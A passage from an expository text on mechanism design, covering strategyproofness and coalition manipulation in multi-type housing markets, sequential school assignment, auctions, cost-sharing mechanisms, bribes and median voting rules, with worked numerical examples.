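Both mechanisms are individually rational, meaning no honest agent ends up with a bundle she likes less than her endowment. Konishi, Quint and Wako proved in 2001 that no individually rational and strategyproof mechanism is always efficient in these markets, even with separable preferences. Feng therefore asks which weaker forms of efficiency are possible.

With separable preferences, typewise top trading cycles is the only individually rational and strategyproof mechanism for which reallocating goods of a single kind, such as cars, can never help somebody without hurting anybody else. Bundled top trading cycles is the only individually rational and strongly group strategyproof mechanism under which no two agents would both gain by exchanging their final bundles. This second result also holds when agents may have any strict preferences.

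In *Characterizing the typewise top-trading-cycles mechanism for multiple-type housing markets*, Feng, Klaus and Klijn (2024) give another characterization of typewise trading, as the only mechanism that is individually rational, strategyproof, nonbossy and unanimous. A unanimous mechanism gives every agent her favourite bundle whenever that is feasible.

Far fewer mechanisms are group strategyproof in the strong sense. Feng and colleagues find that if such a mechanism is also individually rational and treats agents alike whatever their names, it must divide the kinds of goods into those that agents trade only as a bundle and those that they never trade. The practice could, for example, allow trades of October weekends and fix the November plan. If the mechanism must also treat all kinds alike, it has to either bundle everything or allow no trade.

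None of these mechanisms is unanimous when there are several kinds of goods, and a case with two agents shows why. Suppose a mechanism is individually rational, unanimous and at least weakly group strategyproof.

1. In the original example, the agents can obtain both swaps by claiming to want both, because the mechanism is unanimous. Each would then get 2, so honest reports must not lead to no trade. They cannot lead to a single swap either, since one agent would end up with −1. Honest reports must therefore lead to both swaps.
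2. Now suppose agent 2 wants both swaps and agent 1 is as before. If agent 1 claims that swapping cars would cost her 5, the mechanism cannot swap the cars. Agent 2 can still secure the house swap by claiming to want only that one, which makes it the favourite of both reports. Strategyproofness then requires that she get it by being honest too. So agent 1 can obtain the house swap alone, her favourite outcome, by exaggerating, and an honest report must get her the same.
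3. Agent 2 wanted both swaps and gets only one. If she pretends to have the preferences from the original example, she gets both, by step 1. The mechanism is therefore not strategyproof, a contradiction.

Bundled trading escapes the contradiction because it is not unanimous, and typewise trading because it makes no trade in step 1.

If preferences need not be separable, even individual strategyproofness conflicts with modest forms of efficiency. In Feng's example, one agent owns house 1 and car 1, and the other owns house 2 and car 2. Both like house 1 with car 2 best and house 2 with car 1 second best, and each ranks her own endowment third and the other's last. Swapping only the houses gives one agent her first choice and the other her second, and swapping only the cars does the reverse. A mechanism that leaves no improvement available from trading a single kind of good has to make one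 of these swaps. Whichever agent gets her second choice can then falsely report that only her first choice is better than her endowment. To make a trade without leaving her worse off than her endowment according to that report, the mechanism has to give her her first choice.

### One kind after another

Different departments often allocate different goods in sequence. *Sequential Mechanisms for Multi-type Resource Allocation* (Sikdar, Guo and colleagues, 2021) mentions a hospital that assigns surgeons, nurses, equipment and rooms to patients. Each department runs its own local mechanism, and the hospital wants to know how the whole sequence behaves. Nobody needs to own anything at the start.

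Sikdar and colleagues assume that preferences are lexicographic, so an agent compares two bundles by the most important kind in which they differ. If houses are more important than cars and an agent's value for a bundle is the sum of her values for its items, the smallest difference in value between two houses must exceed the largest difference between two cars. They also assume that all agents share the same order of importance and that the mechanism allocates the kinds in that order. An agent's preferences over a less important kind may depend on what she already has, as when someone with a remote house wants a bigger car.

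Under these assumptions, the sequence is nonbossy if and only if every local mechanism is nonbossy. The same equivalence holds for efficiency, treating agents alike, treating the items of each kind alike, and a monotonicity condition on how an agent's bundle changes when she ranks some bundles higher. Strategyproof local mechanisms do not guarantee a strategyproof sequence, because a bossy local mechanism can give an agent a reason to lie.

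Suppose agent 1 chooses a house first and always takes the villa. If she ranks the town house above the country house, agent 2 chooses next; otherwise agent 3 does. Agents 2 and 3 both prefer the town house. Agent 2 then chooses a car first, followed by agent 1. Agent 2 wants the small car if she lives in town and the jeep if she lives in the country, and agent 1 wants the small car. If agent 1 truthfully ranks the town house above the country house, agent 2 gets the town house and takes the small car. If agent 1 reverses the two, agent 3 takes the town house, agent 2 gets the country house and takes the jeep, and agent 1 gets both the villa and the small car.

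Sikdar and colleagues prove that a sequence of strategyproof local mechanisms is strategyproof if the local mechanisms are also nonbossy and agents have lexicographic preferences with the same order of importance over the kinds of goods. If preferences are also separable, the local mechanisms need not be nonbossy and the agents need not share an order of importance.

If preferences are not separable and the orders differ, nonbossy parts do not guarantee strategyproofness. Sikdar and colleagues give an example in which agent 2 chooses one of two houses, then agent 1 chooses one of two cars, and each gets the item the other leaves. Agent 1 wants car 1 if she has house 1 and car 2 if she has house 2. Agent 2 prefers house 1 but cares more about getting car 2. If agent 2 honestly takes house 1, agent 1 gets house 2 and takes car 2. If agent 2 takes house 2 instead, agent 1 gets house 1 and takes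 car 1, which leaves car 2 for agent 2. Sikdar and colleagues also show that the general task of finding such a lie is NP-complete, so no fast method that always works is known.

### Coalitions under a shared order of importance

The pact between the owners of the houses and cars worked because agent 1 cared more about houses and agent 2 cared more about cars. If agent 2 also cared more about houses, so that she lost 3 from the house swap and gained 1 from the car swap, the pact would leave her 2 worse off. When all agents rank the kinds of goods in the same strict order of importance, no agent accepts a worse good of a more important kind to get a better good of a less important kind.

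Sikdar and colleagues consider only lies by single agents, but their argument extends to coalitions. Suppose every local mechanism is strategyproof and nonbossy. With a single kind of good and strict preferences, each local mechanism is then strongly group strategyproof. Now suppose a joint lie helps some members of a coalition and hurts none, and consider the most important kind of good for which the lie changes any member's item.

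In the more important kinds, every coalition member gets the same item as before, and so does every outsider. If an outsider got a better item, she and the coalition could lie jointly in a way that helps her and hurts none of them, which strong group strategyproofness forbids. If she got a worse item, the same argument applies with the honest and false reports swapped.

All agents therefore reach this kind with the same items as before, so their true preferences over it are unchanged and the outsiders submit the same rankings. Every coalition member whose item changes must prefer the new one, because no gain in a less important kind could make up for a loss in this one. The coalition has then manipulated the local mechanism for this kind, helping some members and hurting none, which is impossible. So the sequence is strongly group strategyproof.

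Sikdar and colleagues show that, on this domain, every mechanism that is strategyproof and satisfies a suitable form of nonbossiness allocates the kinds one after another by strategyproof, nonbossy local mechanisms. The choice of a later local mechanism may depend on the earlier allocations, but a coalition cannot change that choice without changing those allocations. All these mechanisms, not only fixed sequences, are therefore strongly group strategyproof.

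A mechanism assembled from weakly group strategyproof local mechanisms may not be weakly group strategyproof itself, even if preferences are separable and everyone puts houses first. Suppose agent 1 chooses a house first, and her ranking of the other houses determines whether agent 2 or agent 3 chooses next. Agent 2 has the same role for cars, and her ranking determines whether agent 1 or agent 3 chooses next. If honest rankings would put agent 3 second both times, agents 1 and 2 can exchange favours, as in the tea rule, by changing their lower rankings to let each other choose second. Agent 2 may then get a better house and agent 1 a better car, and neither gives up her own first choice.

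A shared order of importance also makes typewise top trading cycles efficient, since the whole mechanism is efficient when its parts are. This is a counterexample to another theorem that Sikdar and colleagues state, that a strategyproof, nonbossy and efficient mechanism must use a serial dictatorship for each kind. Typewise top trading cycles has all three properties under a shared order, but when two agents want the same house and one of them owns it, the owner keeps it, so neither agent always chooses before the other.

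*Mechanism Design for Multi-Type Housing Markets* (2016) proves that when agents may rank the kinds of goods differently by importance, no mechanism for at least three agents and two kinds is individually rational, efficient and strategyproof. This holds even if preferences are lexicographic and separable. The paper also proposes a more flexible version of top trading cycles, which is strongly group strategyproof if agents cannot lie about their importance rankings, but if they can, even a single agent may gain by lying.

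When preferences are separable, only the members of a coalition need to share an order of importance for typewise trading to be safe from their joint misreports. Outsiders may have other orders, because their reports on cars do not depend on which houses they get. The doctors can gain from a pact only if two of them disagree about which month matters more or if their preferences are not lexicographic.

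### Two rounds of school assignment

In the sequences considered so far, everyone receives one item in every round. School districts, by contrast, sometimes run two rounds even though each student needs only one seat. Boston and New York, for example, have assigned places at selective exam schools separately from places at regular schools. Dur and Kesten (2018), in *Sequential versus simultaneous assignment systems and two applications*, show that such systems can fail to be individually strategyproof even if each round is strategyproof on its own.

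Suppose the first round offers one seat at each of two exam schools, X and Y, and the second offers one seat at a regular school, Z. Only students without a seat take part in the second round. Student 1 ranks the schools X, Y, Z, and student 2 ranks them Z, X, Y. Both rounds use serial dictatorship, with student 1 choosing first. If both students rank the available schools honestly in each round, student 1 gets X and student 2 gets Y. Nobody is left for the second round, so Z stays empty.

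If student 2 instead reports in the first round that she finds neither exam school acceptable, she gets Z, her favourite, in the second. The first round is strategyproof if having no seat is worth the same to her whatever she reports, and worth less than Y. Her first-round menu appears to contain only Y and "no seat", but in the whole system she prefers "no seat" because it gives her a chance at Z. As with the bus stop, her report can change which mechanism applies.

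Replacing serial dictatorship would not solve the problem. Dur and Kesten prove that the same student can gain under any pair of mechanisms that never assign anyone an unacceptable seat and never leave empty a seat that a participant in that round prefers to her assignment.

Andersson, Dur and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential School Choice with Public and Private Schools*, study two-stage admissions in Turkey and Sweden. They call a student "straightforward" if she ranks the schools offered in each round in her true order. When both rounds use serial dictatorship, Dur and Kesten's results imply that if any lie helps a student, she does at least as well by skipping the first round, which means reporting all its schools as unacceptable, and being honest in the second. A lie that keeps all her acceptable first-round schools on the list never helps her.

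Even so, deciding whether to skip can be hard. Suppose student 2 values Z at 10, Y at 4 and no seat at 0, and a third student with higher priority at Z may also want it. Skipping is worthwhile only if student 2's chance of getting Z is above 40%, so she has to guess what the others will do. Dur and Kesten show that the waste disappears if the students guess correctly and both rounds use serial dictatorship, because no Nash equilibrium then leaves a seat empty while an eligible student prefers it to her own.

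Teachers in Turkey faced the same decision when the state filled tenured posts in a first round and contractual posts in a second. A teacher might prefer a contractual post in Istanbul to a tenured one in a rural area, but accepting the tenured post excluded her from the second round. Turkey later stopped hiring contractual teachers and now assigns all teachers by a single serial dictatorship. Because all posts are filled in one round, a teacher no longer has to turn down an acceptable post to compete for a better one. When preferences are strict, the procedure is also strongly group strategyproof.

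## Auctions and cost sharing

Prices give agents another way to help each other, because one agent's report can determine what another pays. In a sealed second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. Bidding her true value is therefore best, because she then wins exactly when the price is below that value.

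Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value the item at 10 and 8. If both are honest, bidder 1 wins, pays 8 and gains 2. If bidder 2 bids 0 instead, bidder 1 gains 10 and bidder 2 still gains nothing, so the auction is not strongly group strategyproof. It is weakly group strategyproof. An honest bidder never ends up with less than 0, so anyone who gains strictly from a joint lie must win the item. Since only one bidder can win, a coalition whose members all gain could have only one member, and no bidder can gain by lying alone.

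### Two auctions side by side

Suppose the seller auctions two items in this way at the same time. Bidder 1 values them at 10 and 8, bidder 2 values them at 8 and 10, and each bidder's value for the pair is the sum. If both bid their true values, each wins the item she values more, pays 8 and gains 2. If each instead bids 0 on the item the other values more, each pays nothing and gains 10.

As in the tea rule, neither bidder loses anything by doing the other a favour, and neither has a reason to break the pact. If bidder 1 goes back to bidding 8 on the second item, she still loses it and only raises the price bidder 2 pays. Only the seller is worse off, because her revenue falls from 16 to 0.

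No single bidder can gain here, but only because the values are additive and the bidders submit all their bids at once. Suppose the seller auctions item $a$ first and item $b$ afterwards. Bidder 1 values $a$ at 10, $b$ at 6 and both together at 11, and bidder 2 values $a$ at 9 and does not want $b$. If bidder 1 always bids what the next item would add to what she has, she wins $a$ for 9 and then $b$ for nothing, gaining 2 in total. If she does not bid on $a$, she still gets $b$ for nothing and gains 6. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves by example that no payment rule can make honest bidding always best when the seller starts with the most expensive item and gives each one to the bidder for whom it adds the most value.

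The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism avoids the problem by allocating all the items together. It chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the loss that her presence causes the others. In the example, bidder 2 gets $a$, and bidder 1 gets $b$ for nothing, because bidder 2 would do no better without her. Bidder 1 thus gets by honest bidding the 6 that she could otherwise get only by lying. With one item, VCG is the second-price auction, and with several items and additive values, it is a second-price auction for each item, so it is also vulnerable to the pact between the two bidders.

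### Sharing the cost of a service

Several households may want to use a well and have to decide who joins and who pays what. A Moulin mechanism, named after the economist Hervé Moulin, works as follows:

1. Quote each agent her share of the cost of serving everyone.
2. Drop every agent whose reported value is below her quote.
3. Quote the remaining agents their shares of the cost of serving only them, and repeat until nobody declines. Those who remain get the service and pay their last quotes.

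Suppose the well costs 12 however many households use it, the users split the cost equally, and three households value it at 8, 6 and 3. The first quote is 4, and the third household declines. The next quote is 6, which the other two accept.

The protection against lying comes from the way the shares change as agents leave. Let $\xi_i(S)$ be agent $i$'s share when the mechanism serves the group $S$. The shares are cross-monotonic if

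$$\xi_i(S) \ge \xi_i(T) \quad\text{whenever } i \in S \subseteq T,$$

so an agent's share never falls when others leave. If the shares are cross-monotonic, the mechanism is strongly group strategyproof. To see why, suppose a joint lie leaves no member of a coalition worse off, and let $T$ be the group that gets the service after the lie. Everyone in $T$ pays at most her true value: the outsiders because they reported honestly, and the coalition members because honesty would have given them at least 0. With honest reports, all of $T$ are present at the start. While they are all there, none of their quotes exceeds their share in $T$, so none of them declines. The honest procedure therefore serves all of $T$, and perhaps others as well, at shares that are no higher. Nobody in the coalition can have gained from the lie.

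Without cross-monotonicity, even a single agent may gain by misreporting. Suppose serving one agent costs 4 and serving two costs 12, because the second needs an expensive extension, and they split the cost equally. Two agents each value the service at 5. If both report honestly, both decline the first quote of 6. If one of them reports 6 instead, she stays while the other leaves, her quote falls to 4, and she gains 1.

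### Two services, or one service with two costs

Suppose two agents are offered two services, each of which costs 10 and has its own Moulin mechanism with equal shares. Agent 1 values the services at 9 and 4, and agent 2 values them at 4 and 9. Each mechanism first quotes both agents a price of 5. If they respond honestly, the agent who values the service at 4 declines, and the other declines when her quote rises to 10, so neither agent gets either service. If both agents instead accept both services at 5, each pays 10 for services worth 13 to her and gains 3.

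Each agent loses 1 on one service and gains 4 on the other, so the pact is like a vote trade, except that it involves prices. As with the votes on the boat and the pier, each component is strongly group strategyproof on its own. The pact also needs enforcement. If agent 1 honestly declines the service she values less, its mechanism serves nobody, and she gains 4 instead of 3. Agent 2 still pays 5 for a service worth 4 to her.

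The problem disappears if the designer offers the two services only as a package. The package is a single service with two cost components, and an agent's share of its cost is the sum of her shares of the components. Cross-monotonic shares don't fall when other agents leave, so their sum doesn't either. The summed shares are therefore cross-monotonic too, and the mechanism remains strongly group strategyproof. In the example, each agent is quoted 10 for a package worth 13 to her, and both accept honestly.

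Packaging has the same drawback as bundled top trading cycles. If both agents value the first service at 9 and the second at 0, separate mechanisms provide the first service at a price of 5 per agent, and each agent gains 4. If the two services are offered only as a package at 10 per agent, neither agent buys it.

### Groups that bid in an auction

An auction and a cost-sharing mechanism can also be nested, so that groups bid against each other and the winning group divides its bill among members. *When Bidders Are DAOs* is motivated by ConstitutionDAO, an online group with more than 17,000 members that raised about $47 million in 2021 and bid unsuccessfully for an original copy of the US Constitution. In the model, all members of a winning group can enjoy the item, but the group can exclude those who do not pay. Exclusion is essential because if every member had access and paid an equal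 share, some would understate their values and leave the others to win the item for them.

With one item, nesting can work. Each group bids the largest amount that some of its members could split equally without anyone paying more than her value. The auctioneer runs a second-price auction among the groups, and the winning group divides the price by a Moulin mechanism with equal shares. Suppose a group's members value the item at 9, 6 and 2. Equal shares could raise 9 from one member, 12 from two or 6 from all three, so the group bids 12. If the rival group bids 10, the first group wins and pays 10. The mechanism first quotes each member 3.33. The member who values the item at 2 declines, and the other two pay 5 each.

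The paper proves that no single member can gain by lying. Apart from ties between group bids, the nested mechanism is also weakly group strategyproof. Members of a coalition who all gain strictly from a joint lie must all end up with the item, so they all belong to the winning group. The rival groups' bids fix the price, and the group wins exactly when its own Moulin mechanism would serve somebody at that price. The coalition therefore faces a Moulin mechanism with a fixed cost, and it cannot manipulate such a mechanism.

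The drawback of this protection is that a group cannot bid everything the item is worth to its members. The three members' values add up to 17, but the group bids only 12 and would lose to a single rival who values the item at 13. In the worst case, the total value of a group of $\ell$ members is $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1\ell$ times its bid. The mechanism's total value can fall short of the optimum by almost the same factor. The paper proves that no strategyproof mechanism of this nested form can guarantee a better factor if it treats equal bids within a group equally.

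If the seller has several items and values are additive, running a copy of this mechanism for each item preserves individual strategyproofness but not group strategyproofness. When each group has one member, the copies are separate second-price auctions, which together are not group strategyproof.

Individual strategyproofness fails once members want at most one item each. In the paper's counterexample, a group of two competes with a single rival for items $r$ and $s$. Choosing convenient numbers gives these values:

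| | Item $r$ | Item $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Member 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Rival | 10 | 1 |

The auctioneer uses VCG, and the group divides its bill by the Moulin mechanism with equal shares. If the group wins $r$, the rival gets $s$ instead and loses 9 in value, so the group pays 9. If the group wins $s$, the rival still gets $r$, and the group pays nothing. The group also needs a rule for turning its members' reports into a bid. The counterexample assumes only that, under this rule, a member can get the group the item she wants by bidding high enough for it.

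Whatever rule the group uses, one member has a reason to lie. Suppose the group wins $r$ with honest reports. Member 2 declines the first quote of 4.50 and gets nothing, while member 1 pays 9. Member 2 could have gained 1 by bidding high enough for $s$, which she would have got free. Now suppose the group wins $s$ or nothing with honest reports. Member 1 gets no benefit, but she could have gained at least 3 by bidding high enough for $r$, which she would have got for at most 9.

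The group's cost-sharing mechanism is strategyproof when the item and the bill are fixed, but here a member's report also affects which item the group wins and how much it owes. As in the bus stop example, an agent can gain by changing which mechanism applies. The paper shows that when agents want only one item each, no strategyproof nested mechanism with $n$ participants can guarantee more than $1/n$ of the highest possible total value. One reason is that the auctioneer cannot tell whether high bids for several items come from several members who want different items or from a single member who would be happy with any one of them.

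### Double auctions built from modules

Some conditions on the components do guarantee group strategyproofness. Dütting, Talgam-Cohen and Roughgarden (2017), in *Modularity and greed in double auctions*, study markets in which each buyer wants one unit of a good and each seller has one unit. They assemble the auction from three modules. One ranks the buyers, another ranks the sellers, and a composition rule decides whether the next buyer and seller in the rankings trade. A buyer who trades pays the lowest value she could have reported and still traded, and a seller who trades receives the highest cost she could have reported and still traded.

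Individual strategyproofness requires the rankings to order buyers by value and sellers by cost, even when a better offer never lowers an agent's rank and the composition rule never rejects a better pair after accepting a worse one in the same position. Dütting and colleagues show why with two buyers who value the good at 20 and 3, and two sellers with costs of 10 and 0. The sellers' ranking always puts the seller with a cost of 10 first. The buyers' ranking multiplies the second buyer's report by ten, so she scores 30 and ranks first. She is paired with the seller whose cost is 10, they have nothing to gain from trading, and the auction stops. If she reports 1 instead, she falls to second place. The first buyer then trades with the seller whose cost is 10, and the second buyer trades with the other seller and pays nothing.

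Ranking agents from best to worst does not stop coalitions from gaining by misreporting. With such rankings, a composition rule that accepts pairs as long as the buyer's value is at least the seller's cost gives VCG for a double auction. Suppose there is one buyer who values the good at 6 and one seller with a cost of 4. If both report truthfully, the buyer pays 4, the seller receives 6, and each gains 2. If the buyer reports 10 and the seller reports 0, the buyer pays 0, the seller receives 10, and each gains 6. The market organiser covers the difference between the two prices, which rises from 2 to 10. The joint misreport works because each agent's report sets only the other's price, just as each report in the tea rule decided only the other's prize.

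McAfee's trade reduction mechanism fixes this by going through the pairs from worst to best instead, rejecting them until it has rejected one that could have traded without a loss. It accepts the rest. Suppose buyers value the good at 10 and 6, and sellers have costs of 1 and 4. The mechanism rejects the buyer at 6 and the seller at 4. The other two trade, with the buyer paying 6 and the seller receiving 4, so each trader's price now comes from an agent who does not trade.

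Dütting and colleagues prove that a double auction assembled in this backward order is weakly group strategyproof under two conditions:

- Each ranking decides whom to reject next by giving every remaining agent a score. An agent's score improves with her own offer and may otherwise depend only on who remains and on the reports of agents already rejected.
- The composition rule decides whether to stop by looking only at the reports of agents already rejected.

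They show that such an auction belongs to a class, called deferred-acceptance auctions, that other researchers had already proved weakly group strategyproof. (These auctions can also run as clock auctions, in which agents drop out as prices get worse.)

Suppose every member of a coalition gains strictly from a joint lie, and compare the order of rejections with and without the lie. Rejected agents get nothing, so everyone the auction rejects after the lie is an honest outsider. Consider the first step at which the two orders differ, and suppose the auction rejects agent $i$ when everyone is honest and agent $j$ after the lie. Since $j$ is an outsider, her report has not changed, so $i$ must have avoided rejection by exaggerating her willingness to trade. Then $i$ trades at a price no better for her than her true value or cost, so she does not gain. If the orders never differ, the same agents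 trade. Their prices depend only on the reports of the rejected agents, so the prices are also the same.

The guarantee does not extend to strong group strategyproofness, because a rejected agent can help another agent without losing anything. In the example, the rejected seller can raise the other seller's payment from 4 to 5 by reporting a cost of 5 instead of 4, and the rejected buyer can lower the other buyer's price from 6 to 5 by reporting 5 instead of 6. Dütting and colleagues note that all common double auctions allow this.

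If there are no restrictions on who may trade, the mechanism loses only the least valuable of the $k$ worthwhile trades, so it keeps at least $(k-1)/k$ of the possible gains. No weakly group strategyproof mechanism has a better worst-case guarantee in this setting. But when only one pair can trade profitably, nobody trades.

### Coalitions that can pay their members

Agents who can pay for items and services can usually pay each other as well. Strong group strategyproofness does not prevent them from paying each other to lie, as the example of the well shows. Household 3 values access at 3 and declines a quote of 4. If she reports a value of 4, all three households pay 4, so the other two save 2 each and she loses 1. No coalition can gain without payments between its members, but if household 1 pays her 1.50 to lie, both end up 0.50 better off.

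Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, ask whether a mechanism for public projects can resist coalitions whose members can pay each other. Each agent reports a project's value to her, net of her share of the cost, and the mechanism carries out the project if the reports add up to at least 0. Any strategyproof mechanism that always takes the efficient decision must be a Groves mechanism, a class that includes VCG. Agent $i$ receives an amount $h_i$, which may depend on the others' reports but not on her own, plus the sum of the others' reports if the project goes ahead. Honesty is best for her because, apart from $h_i$, her payoff from the project equals its total value to everyone.

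The pivotal mechanism is a Groves mechanism that sets $h_i$ so that an agent pays only if her report changes the decision. Suppose three agents value a project at −3, 1 and 1. The project fails if they report honestly. If the second and third agents both report 3, it goes ahead. Neither pays, because it would still have gone ahead if either had reported 0. Each gains 1, so the mechanism is not even weakly group strategyproof. But the lie is risky, because if the first agent had reported −5, each liar would have changed the decision and paid 2 for a project worth 1 to her.

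No other choice of the amounts $h_i$ solves the problem. Take two agents who share their total payoff, and hold everyone else's reports fixed.

1. As long as the project fails, $h_1 + h_2$ must not vary with their reports. Otherwise the pair would pick the reports that make it largest.
2. For any two reports by agent 2, agent 1 can report a value so low that the project fails in both cases. Her own report then stays fixed, and so does $h_2$. By the first step, $h_1$ must be the same for both reports, so it cannot depend on agent 2's report at all. Likewise, $h_2$ cannot depend on agent 1's report.
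3. If the project goes ahead, each agent also receives the other's report. The pair can therefore gain as much as it likes by exaggerating.

Green and Laffont prove that the same conclusion holds even if the designer only needs to prevent manipulation by coalitions of one particular size, whatever that size is. If the designer knows which coalitions exist, she can treat each one as a single agent and give it no reason to misreport, but she usually does not know.

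Manipulation by coalitions is less of a concern in a large population, where a small coalition rarely changes the decision. Suppose agents draw their values from a normal distribution, and a coalition must choose its false reports without knowing the outsiders' reports. As the population size $N$ grows, it becomes very unlikely that any coalition noticeably smaller than $\sqrt N$ can raise each member's expected payoff by even a small fixed amount. This result does not cover small committees or auctions with a few bidders.

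### Coalitions that do not know their members' values

Coalition members may not know each other's values. Suppose bidder 1 in a second-price auction values the item at 10 and promises to pay 1 to a rival who values it at 8 if the rival bids 0. A rival who does not want the item can claim to value it at 8 and collect the payment for bidding 0, which she would have done anyway.

Crémer (1996), in *Manipulation by Coalition Under Asymmetric Information*, requires a coalition to have a strategyproof mechanism that collects its members' values and determines their false reports and side payments. According to the summary in Schummer (2000), *Manipulation through Bribes*, when a decision has two outcomes, some Groves mechanisms resist manipulation by every pair of agents under this requirement. Some group of three can manipulate any Groves mechanism, but two of the three can always then cheat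 the third. Green and Laffont's impossibility result thus relies partly on assuming that coalitions know their members' values or can trust what their members say.

A coalition does not need a strategyproof plan if its members are content to gain on average. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 10 and knows only that her rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. If both bid honestly, she expects to pay 5 and gain 5. If she pays the rival 1 to stay out, she gains 9 for certain, even though she sometimes pays a rival who never wanted the item. A rival who expects to lose anyway is glad to accept. *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions* concludes that no efficient and strategyproof auction resists very simple collusion, even when the bidders do not know each other's values. Crémer's requirement therefore seems too demanding to reassure sellers much.

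### Bribes and posted prices

Schummer drops the requirement of efficiency and asks which mechanisms resist the simplest side payment, in which one agent pays another to misreport while everyone else, including the payer, reports honestly. He calls a strategyproof mechanism bribe-proof if no such deal can benefit both agents.

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and each agent's set of possible valuations is connected, so that any valuation can change gradually into any other. Schummer proves that under a bribe-proof mechanism, no agent's payoff can depend on another agent's report. The reason is that an agent whose report changes the outcome is almost indifferent to the change when her valuation is near the point where it occurs. If the change affected anyone else's payoff, a small bribe would be enough to get her to misreport.

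One of his examples concerns two people in neighbouring offices with air conditioners. The first person's machine is noisy, and the noise is as bad for the second person as losing 1 unit of money. If each person decides whether to run her own machine, and the first pays the second 1 unit when she runs the noisy one, the rule is bribe-proof. The second person is equally well off whether or not the noisy machine runs, so she has no reason to bribe her neighbour.

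Fewer such rules are possible when agents' valuations can vary in more ways. If an agent's valuation of any one outcome can always be raised relative to all the others, a bribe-proof mechanism must choose the same outcome and payments whatever the agents report. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami, 2003) reaches this conclusion under weaker assumptions about the possible valuations.

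The conclusion is milder when each agent cares only about whether she gets a service and what she pays. Her payoff cannot depend on the others' reports, so her price cannot either, and the mechanism must offer her a take-it-or-leave-it price fixed in advance. Goldberg and Hartline proved in 2005 that essentially only such posted prices resist all coalitions with side payments in these settings.

Unlike second-price auctions and Moulin mechanisms, posted prices remain safe from collusion when a designer runs several of them side by side. If no agent's report affects another's payoff in any component, the same is true of the combined mechanism, so agents cannot misreport to help one another in return for similar help or money.

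But posted prices may not cover costs or allocate scarce goods. In the example with two services, a price of 5 for each would attract one buyer per service and raise only half of the cost. A seller with only one item might offer it at 5 to bidder 1 and then, if she refuses, to bidder 2. Suppose their values are 6 and 10. If bidder 1 is honest, she accepts and gains 1, but bidder 2 can pay her 2 to refuse. Bidder 1 then gains 2 and bidder 2 gains 3. The bribe is worthwhile because bidder 2's chance to buy depends on what bidder 1 reports, even though bidder 2's price is fixed.

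Compensation can achieve more if honesty only has to be best for a coalition when everyone outside it is honest. In Safronov's *Coalition-proof full efficient implementation*, each pair of agents compensate each other for the effects of their reports. An honest agent is then guaranteed her expected payoff from efficient decisions, whatever the others do. If everyone outside a coalition is honest, the coalition gets the rest of the total payoff, so under certain conditions it cannot gain by making the decision less efficient. This applies the principle of the air conditioners to everyone, but it offers less than strategyproofness, which makes honesty best for each agent even when the others lie.

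### Public goods and voting

Even without side payments, coalitions can force a designer to ignore how much people want a public good. *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* (Bierbrauer and Hellwig, 2015) gives an example with ten people and a cost of 4 per person. Seven people value the good at 3 and three value it at 10. Their total value of 51 exceeds the total cost of 40, so an efficient mechanism provides the good. Under VCG with equal cost shares, everyone then pays 4, and the seven people lose 1 each. None of them can prevent this alone, but if all seven report 0, the reported total falls to 30, the mechanism does not provide the good, and nobody pays.

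Bierbrauer and Hellwig consider mechanisms that treat everyone alike and make honesty best for each person, whatever they believe about the others. They also require that no coalition can help some of its members without hurting others, though this applies only to coalitions that no smaller group within them would break up. Under these conditions, everyone must pay the same amount, which can depend only on whether the mechanism provides the good. The decision to provide it can depend only on how many people would gain from the good at that price. The mechanism must therefore be a vote, though not necessarily by simple majority.

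In the example, three people vote in favour and seven against. The seven would also vote against if they valued the good at 0, in which case providing it would be wasteful, so no voting threshold can distinguish the two cases. The designer can change how people vote by charging everyone 1.10 when the mechanism does not provide the good. Each person then pays only 2.90 more if the good is provided than if it is not, so those who value it at 3 vote in favour. But whenever the vote fails, the group pays 11 without getting the good.

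Side payments weaken this case for voting. Suppose five people value the good at 10 and five value it at 3, each pays 4 if it is provided, and the mechanism requires six votes. One supporter can pay an opponent 2 to vote in favour. The supporter then gains 4 instead of 0, and the opponent gains 1. Bierbrauer and Hellwig accept that voting would probably not be coalition-proof with side payments, but they conjecture that this problem shrinks in large populations, because a small coalition would rarely change the result and each member of a large one would prefer to leave the bribes to others.

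## When preferences over a shared outcome make the two properties coincide

Many of the composite mechanisms so far prevent single agents from gaining by lying, but not coalitions. On some preference domains, however, every strategyproof mechanism is also group strategyproof. On such a domain, a designer can assemble a mechanism however she likes and need only check that no single agent can gain by lying. The best-known example is a group that shares one outcome on a line, such as the site of a bus stop.

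### Medians on a line

Suppose an odd number of agents have single-peaked preferences, and the mechanism selects the median $m$ of their reported best points. If a coalition's lies move the outcome left from $m$ to $y$, more than half of the reports must be at $y$ or to its left. Fewer than half of the true best points are to the left of $m$, so at least one member whose best point is at $m$ or to its right must have reported a point at $y$ or further left. The outcome has moved away from her best point, so she is worse off. The same argument works for moves to the right, so the median is strongly group strategyproof.

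Moulin proved in 1980 that this protection extends to a whole class of rules. As Barberà and colleagues restate his theorem, a rule for $n$ single-peaked agents is strategyproof, treats all agents alike and can produce every outcome on the line if and only if it has the form

$$f(R) = \text{median}\{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n, p_1, \dots, p_{n-1}\},$$

where $\tau_i$ is agent $i$'s best point and the designer fixes the points $p_k$, often called phantom voters, in advance. With three agents, two phantoms at the far left give the leftmost report, and one at each end gives the ordinary median. With phantoms at 4 and 6, reports of 0, 1 and 9 give 4. Phantoms never change their reports, so the proof for the ordinary median applies to all these rules.

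Moulin considered only rules that depend on each person's best point. Barberà and Jackson, and also Sprumont, later extended the result to rules that can use the whole preference, as Hellwig (2021) recounts in *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences*.

This route to the equivalence is laborious because it requires finding all the strategyproof rules on a domain and then testing them against coalitions. *Individual versus group strategy-proofness* (2010), by Barberà, Berga and Moreno, gives a property of the preferences themselves from which the equivalence follows for every rule at once.

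### Sequential inclusion

Take a profile $R$ and two outcomes $y$ and $z$, and consider the agents who strictly prefer $y$ to $z$. If a coalition moves the outcome from $z$ to $y$ and all its members gain, they all belong to this set. For two agents $i$ and $j$ in the set, write $i \succsim j$ if

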